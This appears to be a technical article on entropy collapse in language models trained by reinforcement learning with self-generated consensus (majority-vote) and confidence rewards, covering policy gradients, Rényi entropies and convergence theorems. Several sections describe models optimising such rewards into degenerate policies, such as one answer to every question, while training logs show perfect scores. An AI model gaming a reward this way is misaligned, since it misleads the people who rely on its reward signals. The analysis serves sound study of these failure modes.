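# Entropy Collapse and Degenerate Answers When Language Models Are Rewarded for Agreeing With Themselves

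## What is a consensus reward, and which kinds of entropy can collapse?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model with fixed weights defines a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ denotes the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ under weights $\theta$. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy.

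Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that rollouts with a high reward become more probable. For mathematics problems, the usual choice is a ground-truth reward. A program extracts the final answer from the rollout, compares it with the known correct answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This works well, but it requires an answer key, which nobody can supply for hard enough problems.

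A consensus reward replaces the answer key with a vote among the model's own answers. The model attempts the same problem many times, and a rollout earns the reward if its final answer matches the most common one. Researchers have reported large gains in accuracy from this method, but also a characteristic failure in which the model's answers become less varied, whether or not they are right. Long training can end with the model giving the same answer to every question. This loss of variety is called entropy collapse, after the standard measure of uncertainty. A language model has more than one kind of entropy, and one kind can fall while another does not.

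### The training loop

Majority voting began as a way to get better answers out of a model without training it: sample several solutions, group them by final answer, return the answer of the largest group. Some researchers then fine-tuned models on the winning answers, usually for one round or a few. In 2025 two groups put the vote inside a reinforcement learning loop that can run indefinitely. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, named their method Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, because they trained on the unlabelled test questions themselves. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, named theirs Self-Rewarded Training (SRT) and ran it mostly on ordinary training sets. The loop is the same in both:

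1. Take a batch of prompts and sample $n$ rollouts for each from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answers and count them. The most common one becomes the pseudo-label, which does the job of the known correct answer.
3. Give reward 1 to each rollout whose answer equals the pseudo-label, and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the weights with these rewards and go back to step 1 with the changed model.

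In symbols, with $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ for the final answer of a rollout,

$$\hat a(x) = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf 1[\mathrm{ans}(y_j)=a], \qquad r(y_i) = \mathbf 1[\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = \hat a(x)].$$

The two groups' methods differ slightly. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per prompt for the vote and kept 32 of them for the update. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 prompts per step and 32 rollouts per prompt, with the same rollouts used for the vote and the update. They excluded rollouts with no readable answer from the vote, and dropped a prompt from the batch if none of its rollouts had a readable answer. The pseudo-code in *TTRL* uses Python's standard counter, which breaks ties by choosing the tied answer that appeared first, so if 64 rollouts produce 64 different answers, the first becomes the pseudo-label.

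Because of step 4, the labels change as the model changes. Zuo and colleagues consider this a strength, since an improved model also votes better. They report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. But this arrangement also means that no information from outside the model ever corrects the vote.

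At the start of training, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of those AIME problems, yet Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the individual rewards were what an answer key would have given. They attribute this to a "lucky hit", in which the pseudo-label is wrong but every rollout with some *other* wrong answer still gets 0, the right reward for it. Suppose the pseudo-label is wrong, a share $m$ of the rollouts gives it, and a share $c$ gives the correct answer. Only those two groups then get mistaken rewards, so the reward accuracy is $1 - m - c$. The untrained model's most frequent answer took only 16.6% of its predictions, so $m$ was small and most rewards were right. This high accuracy depended on the answers being scattered. If all rollouts settle on the same wrong answer, $m = 1$ and every reward is mistaken.

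More votes do not help when the policy's most probable answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) splits the pseudo-label's error into two parts. The first is sampling error, which occurs when the most common answer among $n$ rollouts is not the policy's most probable answer. The second is bias, which occurs when the policy's most probable answer is itself wrong. For a question with two possible answers, of which the policy gives the correct one with probability $\rho$, the paper bounds the probability of a sampling error by $\exp(-2n(\rho - \tfrac12)^2)$. This bound shrinks quickly as $n$ grows, but the bias does not shrink. If the policy is right in 30% of its rollouts on such a question, a majority vote over 65 rollouts will pick the wrong answer at least 99.4% of the time. Without outside information,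 a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one, because the votes are just as lopsided.

The vote also discards information by reducing the whole distribution of answers to one label, so a 33-to-31 split yields as firm a label as a unanimous group. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes this loss at length.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort the rewards that a model can generate for itself into those based on agreement across rollouts and those based on the model's certainty within one rollout, such as low entropy over the next token. Rewards based on certainty, called confidence rewards, use only the model's own token probabilities. Unlike consensus rewards, they need no vote or extractable final answer.

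### From reward to update

A reward is a number attached to a finished text, and the update has to turn it into a change of weights. The standard tool is the policy gradient. In the form that Shafayat and colleagues give,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad A(y) = r(y) - \mathbb E_{y'}[r(y')].$$

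Here $J$ is the expected reward, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make rollout $y$ more probable. The advantage $A(y)$ sets the sign and size of the step, so a rollout becomes more probable if its reward is above the policy's average on that prompt and less probable if it is below.

Nobody knows the policy's true average, so algorithms estimate it from the group of rollouts at hand. SRT uses a method called RLOO, which compares each rollout with the mean reward of the others. TTRL uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its advantage is

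$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

for a group of $G$ rollouts. GRPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to push that token much further in one update.

If 24 rollouts in a group of 32 agree, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each majority rollout has an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the eight dissenters about −1.73. If 31 agree, each majority rollout's advantage drops to about +0.18, and the one dissenter gets −5.57. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the dissenter's penalty this large; under RLOO, which doesn't divide, a lone dissenter gets −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division gives extra weight to questions with little variation in reward. With a consensus reward, those are the questions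 on which the model already nearly agrees with itself.

When all 32 rollouts agree, every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every $r_i - \mathrm{mean}$ is zero, so the group yields no reward gradient. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to make the quotient 0.) As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out for GRPO in general, this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong. A ground-truth reward also yields no gradient when every rollout is wrong, but the rewards are then all 0 and the failure is visible in the training log, whereas with a consensus reward the log shows a perfect score.

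One force remains. Most of these algorithms add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The full objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb E_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb E_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

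The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the trained policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Shafayat and colleagues used 0.001, which makes the penalty very weak.

The penalty does not depend on the reward, so it keeps acting on unanimous groups. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this in agents that act over several turns. They sorted prompts into six buckets by the variance of the reward within a group. The gradient from the reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms was flat across the buckets. A unanimous prompt therefore still produces an update, but one unrelated to the task. Updates on other prompts can also change how the model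 answers a unanimous prompt, because all prompts share one set of weights.

### Three entropies

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero if one outcome is certain, and $\log_2 N$ bits if $N$ outcomes are equally likely. (Training code mostly uses natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

Token entropy is the version that appears in most training logs. At position $t$ of a response it is

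$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ the text so far. Averaging over positions, rollouts and prompts gives a single number for the policy. Both *No Free Lunch* (2025) and *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) use this average, under the name policy entropy. It is cheap, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

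Answer entropy ignores the wording and looks only at where the rollouts end up. Let $p(a \mid x)$ be the total probability of all responses to $x$ that finish with answer $a$. Then

$$H(A \mid X) = \mathbb E_x\Big[-\sum_a p(a \mid x) \log p(a \mid x)\Big].$$

Answer entropy is the kind of entropy most closely related to the consensus reward. The majority share is the probability that a rollout gives the majority answer. When it reaches 1 on a prompt, the answer entropy for that prompt is zero.

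Marginal answer entropy pools the answers to all prompts before it measures their spread:

$$H(A) = -\sum_a \bar p(a) \log \bar p(a), \qquad \bar p(a) = \mathbb E_x[p(a \mid x)].$$

$H(A \mid X)$ is the mean of the entropies of the answer distributions for each question, and $H(A)$ is the entropy of the mean distribution. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) describes them this way for a different purpose. Their difference is the mutual information, $I(X;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid X)$, which measures how much the answer depends on the question.

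A toy case shows why the distinction matters. The training code samples 32 rollouts for each of four prompts, whose correct answers are 7, 12, 30 and 45.

| Policy | $H(A \mid X)$ | $H(A)$ | Average consensus reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the correct answer to each prompt | 0 | 2 bits | 1 | 100% |
| Always the correct answer to the *next* prompt | 0 | 2 bits | 1 | 0% |
| 7 to every prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
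| A random pick from the four answers | 2 bits | 2 bits | about 1/3 | 25% |

The top three policies all earn full reward and have zero answer entropy. Only $H(A)$ shows whether a model's answers depend on the question, and only accuracy distinguishes the correct model from the one that is always wrong. The random policy earns a third rather than a quarter because the vote goes to whichever answer happens to lead. Shafayat and colleagues observe that giving an identical response to everything is an optimal policy under their reward. The policy in the first row is also optimal, but long SRT training on a large dataset ended near the third row.

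The interpretation of $H(A)$ depends on the dataset. It cannot exceed 2 bits on a four-option multiple-choice test, and it will be low even for a perfect model if most of the problems share one correct answer.

$H(A)$ is never smaller than $H(A \mid X)$, so if the marginal answer entropy falls to zero, the answer entropy has fallen to zero too. Token entropy constrains these two quantities much less. A model can phrase its reasoning in many ways and always finish with 7, which leaves token entropy high and both answer entropies at zero. Low token entropy can also coexist with varied answers, because uncertainty adds up over the tokens of a response. A response of 1,000 tokens at 0.01 bits each carries 10 bits, enough for about a thousand equally likely answers. A flat token-entropy curve is therefore poor evidence that answers remain varied or still depend on the prompt. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang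 and colleagues make this argument about the reasoning text instead of the final answer $A$: entropy within a prompt can stay high while the reasoning loses its dependence on the prompt.

### Counting success over several attempts

A model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from a second try, and average accuracy does not capture this loss. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ per rollout, pass@k equals $1 - (1-p)^k$.

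In practice $p$ is unknown, and plugging an estimate into that formula gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore sample $n \ge k$ rollouts per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb E_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ rollouts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct rollouts out of 32, the estimate of pass@8 is 0.44, while the naive formula gives 0.40. At large $k$, the measure approximates coverage, the share of problems the model can solve in at least one attempt. It can be much higher than single-try accuracy. The code model of Chen and colleagues solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

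In the toy case, the policy that answers 7 to everything has a pass@k of 25% for every $k$. The random guesser also has 25% at $k = 1$ but reaches 90% at $k = 8$. Pass@k therefore reflects a loss of variety that average accuracy does not, but guessing also raises it considerably when there are few possible answers.

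## Why does rewarding agreement lower entropy?

A consensus reward depends only on the distribution of the model's answers to a prompt, not on the correct answer, so its average is a property of that distribution. For the common forms of the reward, this average is either the negative of an entropy or a decreasing function of one.

### Average reward as a measure of concentration

Take a single prompt, and let $p(a)$ be the probability that a rollout ends with answer $a$. The easiest case is a reward of $\log p(a)$, whose expected value is

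$$\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) = -H(p).$$

This is minus the Shannon entropy of the answers, so a policy that maximizes the reward minimizes answer entropy by definition.

A reward of $p(a)$ is closer to what is used in practice. It equals the chance that a second rollout agrees with the first, and a trainer can estimate it by counting how many other rollouts give the same answer. Its expected value is $\sum_a p(a)^2$. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, arrived at this sum by asking what principle underlies majority voting. They noted that it is largest when all the probability is on one outcome, though they applied it to complete responses rather than final answers.

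The third case is the hard majority reward used in TTRL and SRT. With very many rollouts, the pseudo-label is the policy's most probable answer. A rollout matches it with probability $\max_a p(a)$, which is therefore the average reward.

The last two quantities belong to a family of entropies that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_a p(a)^\alpha.$$

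A higher order $\alpha$ gives more weight to the common answers. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the formula becomes Shannon entropy. At $\alpha = 2$ it is $-\log\sum_a p(a)^2$, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes $-\log\max_a p(a)$, the min-entropy. The average agreement reward is therefore $e^{-H_2}$ and the average majority reward is $e^{-H_\infty}$. For a prompt with three answers of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the values are:

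| Reward for answer $a$ | Expected reward | Corresponding entropy |
|---|---|---|
| $\log p(a)$ | −1.03 | Shannon, 1.03 nats |
| $p(a)$ | 0.38 | Rényi of order 2, 0.97 nats |
| 1 if $a$ is the most probable answer, else 0 | 0.5 | min-entropy, 0.69 nats |

All three entropies are zero when one answer has probability 1 and positive otherwise, so the three rewards have the same maximizers. However, they move a policy toward a maximizer in different ways. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) introduces EMPO, a method that groups answers by meaning and rewards each rollout with the probability of its group. The paper describes the effect as approximately minimizing semantic entropy, the Shannon entropy over the groups. By the derivation above, maximizing this reward directly lowers the Rényi entropy of order 2.

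The reward depends on the policy, but the algorithm treats it as a constant. This does not change the direction of the expected update. For the reward $\log p(a)$, the expected update is exactly the gradient of $-H(p)$, because the extra term in the derivative sums to zero over all answers. For $p(a)$, it is half the gradient of $\sum_a p(a)^2$. For the majority reward, it is the gradient of the leading answer's probability, as long as there is a single leader.

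The three rewards treat runners-up differently. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives the advantage of an answer $a$ under the agreement reward as $p(a) - \sum_b p(b)^2$. In the example, this is +0.12 for the leader and −0.08 and −0.18 for the other two. But suppose two answers have probabilities 0.4 and 0.35, and five more have 0.05 each. The sum of squares is then 0.295, so both leading answers have a positive advantage. A majority reward would lower the second answer's probability from the start. The agreement reward raises it for a while as the small ones shrink, although the leader's probability rises faster.

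A higher majority reward does not always mean a lower Shannon entropy. Going from two answers at 0.5 each to three at 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 raises the largest probability and also raises the Shannon entropy, from 0.69 to 1.03 nats. Suppose, though, that an update raises the majority share $s$ and shrinks all other answers in proportion. The entropy is

$$H = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}},$$

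where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other answers after rescaling them to sum to 1. Its derivative with respect to $s$ is $\log\frac{1-s}{s} - H_{\text{rest}}$. Since no other answer is more probable than the leader, $H_{\text{rest}}$ is at least $\log\frac{1-s}{s}$, and the derivative is never positive. It is zero only when all answers are equally probable. An update of this kind, applied to the policy's true favourite, lowers answer entropy at every step, and it makes no difference whether the favourite is correct.

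### With few rollouts

A real vote uses 8, 32 or 64 rollouts, so its winner is sometimes not the policy's most probable answer. In the example, a vote among eight rollouts with ties broken at random picks the most probable answer 68% of the time, the second 23% and the third 9%. A new rollout would match the pseudo-label with probability 0.43, compared with 0.38 under the agreement reward and 0.5 under the large vote. With only one or two rollouts in the vote, an answer $a$ wins with probability exactly $p(a)$, and the hard majority reward equals the agreement reward on average. Using more rollouts therefore moves the target from Rényi entropy of order 2 towards min-entropy.

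The average reward in training logs is higher than this because the rollouts that vote are also the ones that are rewarded. With eight rollouts, it is 0.56 in the example. An agreement reward is also higher when it counts each rollout as agreeing with itself, as EMPO's does. Its expected value for a group of $G$ rollouts is then $\sum_a p(a)^2 + (1-\sum_a p(a)^2)/G$, or 0.46 for eight rollouts instead of 0.38. Counting only the other rollouts removes the excess.

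Entropy can also rise temporarily when the vote goes to an answer other than the model's most likely one. If a large update doubles or triples the weight of the third answer, the three probabilities move closer together before they separate again.

### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues turned this tendency into a theorem about where training ends. They start from the KL-penalized objective. For a fixed reward $r$, its optimum has a closed form, the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. They then use the current policy $\pi_k$ as the reference and the majority reward $r_k$ computed from its rollouts, which gives the target of step $k$:

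$$\pi^*_{k+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_k(x)}.$$

Here $Z_k(x)$ rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Every response with the majority answer gains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling, and every other response keeps its weight. If $s_k$ is the majority share, its target is

$$s^*_{k+1} = \frac{s_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{s_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - s_k}.$$

One full step multiplies the odds $s/(1-s)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. An actual gradient update moves the share only part of the way from $s_k$ to the target.

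The theorem assumes a stable majority, meaning that the vote returns the initial answer at every step, and effective learning, meaning that the majority share rises at every step. From these assumptions, He et al. conclude that the share converges geometrically to 1, at rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, and that the policy ends as the original model restricted to responses with the initial majority answer.

The main text states the second assumption too weakly to guarantee that the share reaches 1. A share that goes 0.60, 0.65, 0.675 and so on rises at every step but never passes 0.7. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to the target, and the share then converges to 1. The rate also depends on the fraction $\eta$ that each update covers. Near the end, each step multiplies the remaining dissent by about $1-\eta(1-e^{-1/\beta})$.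 This factor equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only if $\eta=1$, when every update reaches its optimum. If $\beta$ is small and each update covers a tenth of the distance, each step removes about a tenth of the dissent, and $\beta$ hardly matters.

He and colleagues checked the result on four randomly chosen problems from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. They trained on one problem at a time for 50 steps, with 1,024 rollouts per step to reduce noise in the vote.

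| Problem | Majority share at step 1 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 12.7% | 48.9% | 91.1% | 99.8% |
| 187 | 6.6% | 26.4% | 79.9% | 99.0% |
| 262 | 15.1% | 51.4% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| 122 | 11.3% | 43.6% | 84.3% | 98.5% |

The majority answer's share of rollouts rose at each of the first ten steps on all four problems, and the majority answer never changed. Within 50 updates, nearly all rollouts gave an answer that fewer than one in six had given at the start.

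The geometric rate describes only the tail of these curves. On problem 187, the dissenting share shrank by under 2% per step up to step 15 and by about 10% per step after step 20, with a sudden jump in between. The test also provides little evidence about $e^{-1/\beta}$, because the group's default configuration has no KL term and so no $\beta$ to compare with.

### Does the majority stay put?

Using 1,024 rollouts makes the first assumption easy to satisfy. He et al. used eight in their ordinary runs and write that this gives reasonable stability. The arithmetic above makes that doubtful for prompts with scattered answers. Even a favourite with half the probability and a lead of 20 points loses the vote almost a third of the time with eight rollouts. On the four test problems, the favourite began with only 7% to 15% of the probability, so its lead over the next answer was at most that large.

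*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples a vote needs to reliably find the most probable answer grows as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is that answer's lead in probability over the second most probable. $1/\Delta^2$ is 25 for a lead of 0.2 and 2,500 for a lead of 0.02. For many hard problems, 8 or even 64 rollouts will be too few.

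Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) later proved convergence without this assumption in *PowerFlow*. They replaced the outcome of a single vote with its average over all possible votes, so that the reward for an answer is the probability that it wins. With this reward and any vote of two or more rollouts, the policy converges to the answer that was most probable at the start, provided that every answer initially has nonzero probability and a single answer is the most probable.

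The proof starts with any vote count in which a rival beats the favourite and swaps their two counts. The favourite now beats the rival by the same margin, and this new count is more probable than the original because each rollout is more likely to produce the favourite. Summing over all counts shows that the favourite wins more often than the rival. Each update therefore increases the log-ratio between favourite and rival by $1/\beta$ times the difference in their chances of winning, and Chen and colleagues show that the ratio grows without limit. Hwang and Hwang model training on one problem as a continuous flow with the agreement reward and a weak pull towards the uniform distribution. They also find that, from almost every starting point, the answer that led at the beginning still leads at the end, though the pull leaves the other answers a little probability.

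Both results concern expected updates, but a real run uses one random vote per step, a case Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out. The difference matters more when updates are large. In the three-answer example with $\beta=1$, the second answer wins the vote in 23% of groups of eight. A full step then moves the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13, making the second answer the most likely. Updates in practice are far smaller, so many votes average out before the ranking can change, and a clear favourite will nearly always stay ahead. When two answers are almost level, the early votes can determine which one remains. Entropy goes to zero in either case, so the theorems are a more reliable guide to the loss of variety than to which answer remains.

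### A reference that moves and one that does not

The step from the KL-penalized objective to the update formula involves an easily missed change of reference policy. In the objective, the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. In the formula of He and colleagues and the theorem of Chen and colleagues, it is the policy from the previous step. Penalizing distance from the previous step limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually get from the starting model, because the reference is updated at every step.

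With an initial majority share of 0.5 and $\beta = 1$, the moving reference produces shares of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 after one, two and three full steps, and more than 0.9999 after ten. With a frozen reference, the first full step is the same and the rest never happen. The optimum of the objective is

$$s^* = \frac{s_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{1/\beta}}{s_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - s_{\mathrm{ref}}},$$

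where $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the majority answer's share in the starting model. For these values it is 0.73, and it stays there for as long as training lasts. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, write their objective in this frozen form, with the initial policy as the reference. For an objective like that, convergence to a single answer is false as a mathematical statement whenever $\beta$ is above zero.

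In practice the distinction makes almost no difference, because trainers choose very small coefficients. At the optimum, SRT's $\beta$ of 0.001 multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1000}$. If the majority answer starts with a share of 0.5, *DeepSeekMath*'s 0.04 would leave dissenting answers about one rollout in 70 billion. Keeping 1% for them would require a $\beta$ of about 0.22, and keeping 10% would require about 0.46. A frozen reference at the usual strength therefore permits practically complete collapse at the optimum, although a run may stop long before it gets there.

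A frozen reference also doesn't guarantee that the initial favourite wins. The reward follows whichever answer currently leads, so training can settle on any answer that would lead after its own bonus of $e^{1/\beta}$. In the example with $\beta=1$, this holds for all three answers. Even the third, which starts at 0.2, would have a share of 0.40 against 0.37 for the original favourite if it ever gained the majority. At smaller $\beta$, training can settle on almost any answer. Large votes and small updates keep a run near its original favourite, and the penalty contributes little to this.

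### Reasoning paths and other prompts

The limit in the theorem of He and colleagues is more specific than "the model becomes deterministic", although they use that word. Every response that ends in the majority answer gets the same bonus, so the proportions among those responses never change. If the model reached the answer by algebra in two thirds of such rollouts and by enumeration in one third, it still does so at the end. The total entropy of a response splits into two parts,

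$$H(Y\mid X) = H(A\mid X) + H(Y\mid A, X),$$

the uncertainty about the answer and the uncertainty about the text given the answer. The theorem sends the first part to zero and leaves the second at whatever value it had among responses with the majority answer.

The first part is small. In the example it is 1.03 nats for the whole response, or about 0.001 nats per token over a 1,000-token solution. Unless the routes to the majority answer were already much less varied than the others, the total fall would be too small to see in a training log. Yet He and colleagues report that token entropy falls under the majority reward, and faster than it does with an answer key, so their theorem cannot fully explain the fall.

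The type of update can also lower entropy. The reweighting formula corresponds to what Hwang and Hwang call natural policy gradient, in which each option's score changes by its advantage. In their formula for ordinary policy gradient, the score changes by the advantage multiplied by the option's probability. If two reasoning paths with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 lead to the majority answer, and the remaining 0.5 goes to other answers, both paths have the same advantage, but the ordinary update raises their scores in a ratio of 3 to 2. The more common path gains on the other although the reward does not distinguish between them, so rewarding one answer can also narrow the ways of reaching it. This example is also an idealization, because a language model has no separate score for each path, but it shows that whether the paths keep their relative proportions depends on the type of update.

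The theorem also assumes, in effect, a separate model for each prompt. It predicts one final answer per prompt, but nothing in it implies that different prompts will end with the same answer, so marginal answer entropy could remain as high as the initial majority answers allow.

In practice, a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one can change its answers to others. Two experiments by He and colleagues show how large this effect is. In the first, they sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the rewards from the majority votes, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority reward reached 1.0, which confirms, as they say, that the optimum in their formula is reachable. But accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on the 2023 AMC, an easier competition, dropped to zero. If the model had only settled on its majority answer to each test question,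 it would have scored what its majority vote scored before training. That score was very unlikely to be zero, because in the group's ordinary runs, majority-vote training at first kept pace with answer-key training on the same three tests. Something other than convergence on each prompt therefore caused the drop in accuracy, most likely the long series of updates on stale rollouts, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

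The second experiment had the opposite result. The group trained the model on six MATH-500 problems, one at a time, on which the rollout with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens, a measure of confidence. During this training, the model began to correctly answer two other problems that it had previously got wrong, so reinforcing a mistake on one problem improved the answer to another. Two test problems are very few, but a calculation that handles each prompt separately cannot produce either a gain like this or the drop to zero.

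### Sharpening

The term sharpening, which He and colleagues use for their result, had an earlier and somewhat different meaning. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) asked how a model could get better at a task without any outside information. Self-training cannot create knowledge that the model lacks, but it can make existing knowledge easier to access, because a model may be better at recognizing a good response than at producing one. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a base model towards responses that the model itself scores highly. Their main example of a score is the log-probability of the whole response. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is computationally intractable in the worst case. Training can do that search once and store the result in the weights.

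This helps only if probable responses tend to be good ones. Huang and colleagues tested this without training the models. They sampled 50 responses per question, kept the one with the highest log-probability, and compared it with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Accuracy often improved across the seven models and six tasks. They also plotted the log-probabilities of MATH solutions from one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, and correct solutions had noticeably higher values than incorrect ones.

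This is the most favourable account of what a consensus reward does. If it is right, lowering entropy is how the model improves, and training causes problems only where the model prefers a wrong answer. But the account fits consensus rewards imperfectly, for two reasons.

In the framework of Huang and colleagues, the frozen base model scores the responses. With a KL penalty towards that same model, the optimum is the base distribution raised to a power and rescaled, and Chen and colleagues give the exponent as $1 + 1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the exponent is 2, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The responses keep their ranking and some variety remains. The distribution approaches a single response only as $\beta$ goes to zero. If the trainer instead recomputes both the scores and the reference from the updated policy after every round, the exponent doubles each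 round, and after three rounds the leading answer has 98% of the probability. A consensus reward behaves like this second procedure, because each new vote comes from the policy that the previous vote has already sharpened.

The other difference is whether training sharpens the model towards likely responses or towards common answers. Suppose 5,000 different solutions end in the answer 12, each with probability 0.0001, and one solution ends in 7, with probability 0.001. The answer 12 has a total probability of 0.5 and would win any large vote if the remaining probability is spread across many answers, but the single most probable response ends in 7. The two kinds of sharpening can therefore lead to different answers from the same starting model, and only sharpening towards likely responses requires all but one reasoning path to disappear.

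He et al. extend the word to all rewards that a model generates for itself, and support this with what they call a proof sketch. The sketch covers rewards that increase with the policy's own probability for a response or an answer, but not self-certainty, a confidence reward that needs separate treatment. Their most direct evidence is again a test on single problems. They trained on each of 25 MATH-500 problems separately for 100 epochs, with average log-probability as the reward, and checked whether the greedy answer changed between right and wrong. It changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its correctness didn't change, and the model became more confident in its answer.

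## How do confidence and self-certainty rewards compare with agreement?

A confidence reward scores a rollout by how certain the model was of its own tokens, so it also works for essays or long explanations, which have no single final answer to compare across samples. Confidence and consensus rewards both reduce entropy, but the first acts on the model's next-token distributions and the second on its distribution over final answers, and they fail in different ways.

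### From classifiers to language models

Training on a model's own confidence is older than language models. In semi-supervised learning, a classifier trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Grandvalet and Bengio showed in 2004 that lowering the entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled examples can improve accuracy. He et al. connect this to the principle that a boundary between two classes should run where examples are sparse. If a classifier is unsure about many examples, its boundary probably runs through a crowded region. In 2020, a method called Tent applied the idea to unlabelled test data, updating a trained classifier to make its predictions more confident. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen et al. (2025) name Tent as the method most closely related to RENT, their method for language models.

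A language model writes the text on which its later predictions depend, so it can become more certain either by settling on an answer or by writing something easier to predict. An image classifier lacks the second option because it cannot change the picture it has to classify.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues (2025) with the first study of entropy minimization in language models after pretraining. Their paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, proposed three methods, including EM-RL, which uses reinforcement learning, and EM-INF, which never updates the weights. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) reports that EM-INF brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to the level of GPT-4o or above on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. Because the weights did not change, the gain cannot come from new knowledge,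 which fits the sharpening account of Huang and colleagues.

### The formulas

Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, $y_t$ the token it sampled, $T$ the response length, and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac1T\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p_t)$ | Intuitor |
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t)$ | EM-RL, RENT |
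| Average log-probability | $\frac1T\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | EM-RL |
| Sequence log-probability | $\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Sharpening framework of Huang and colleagues |
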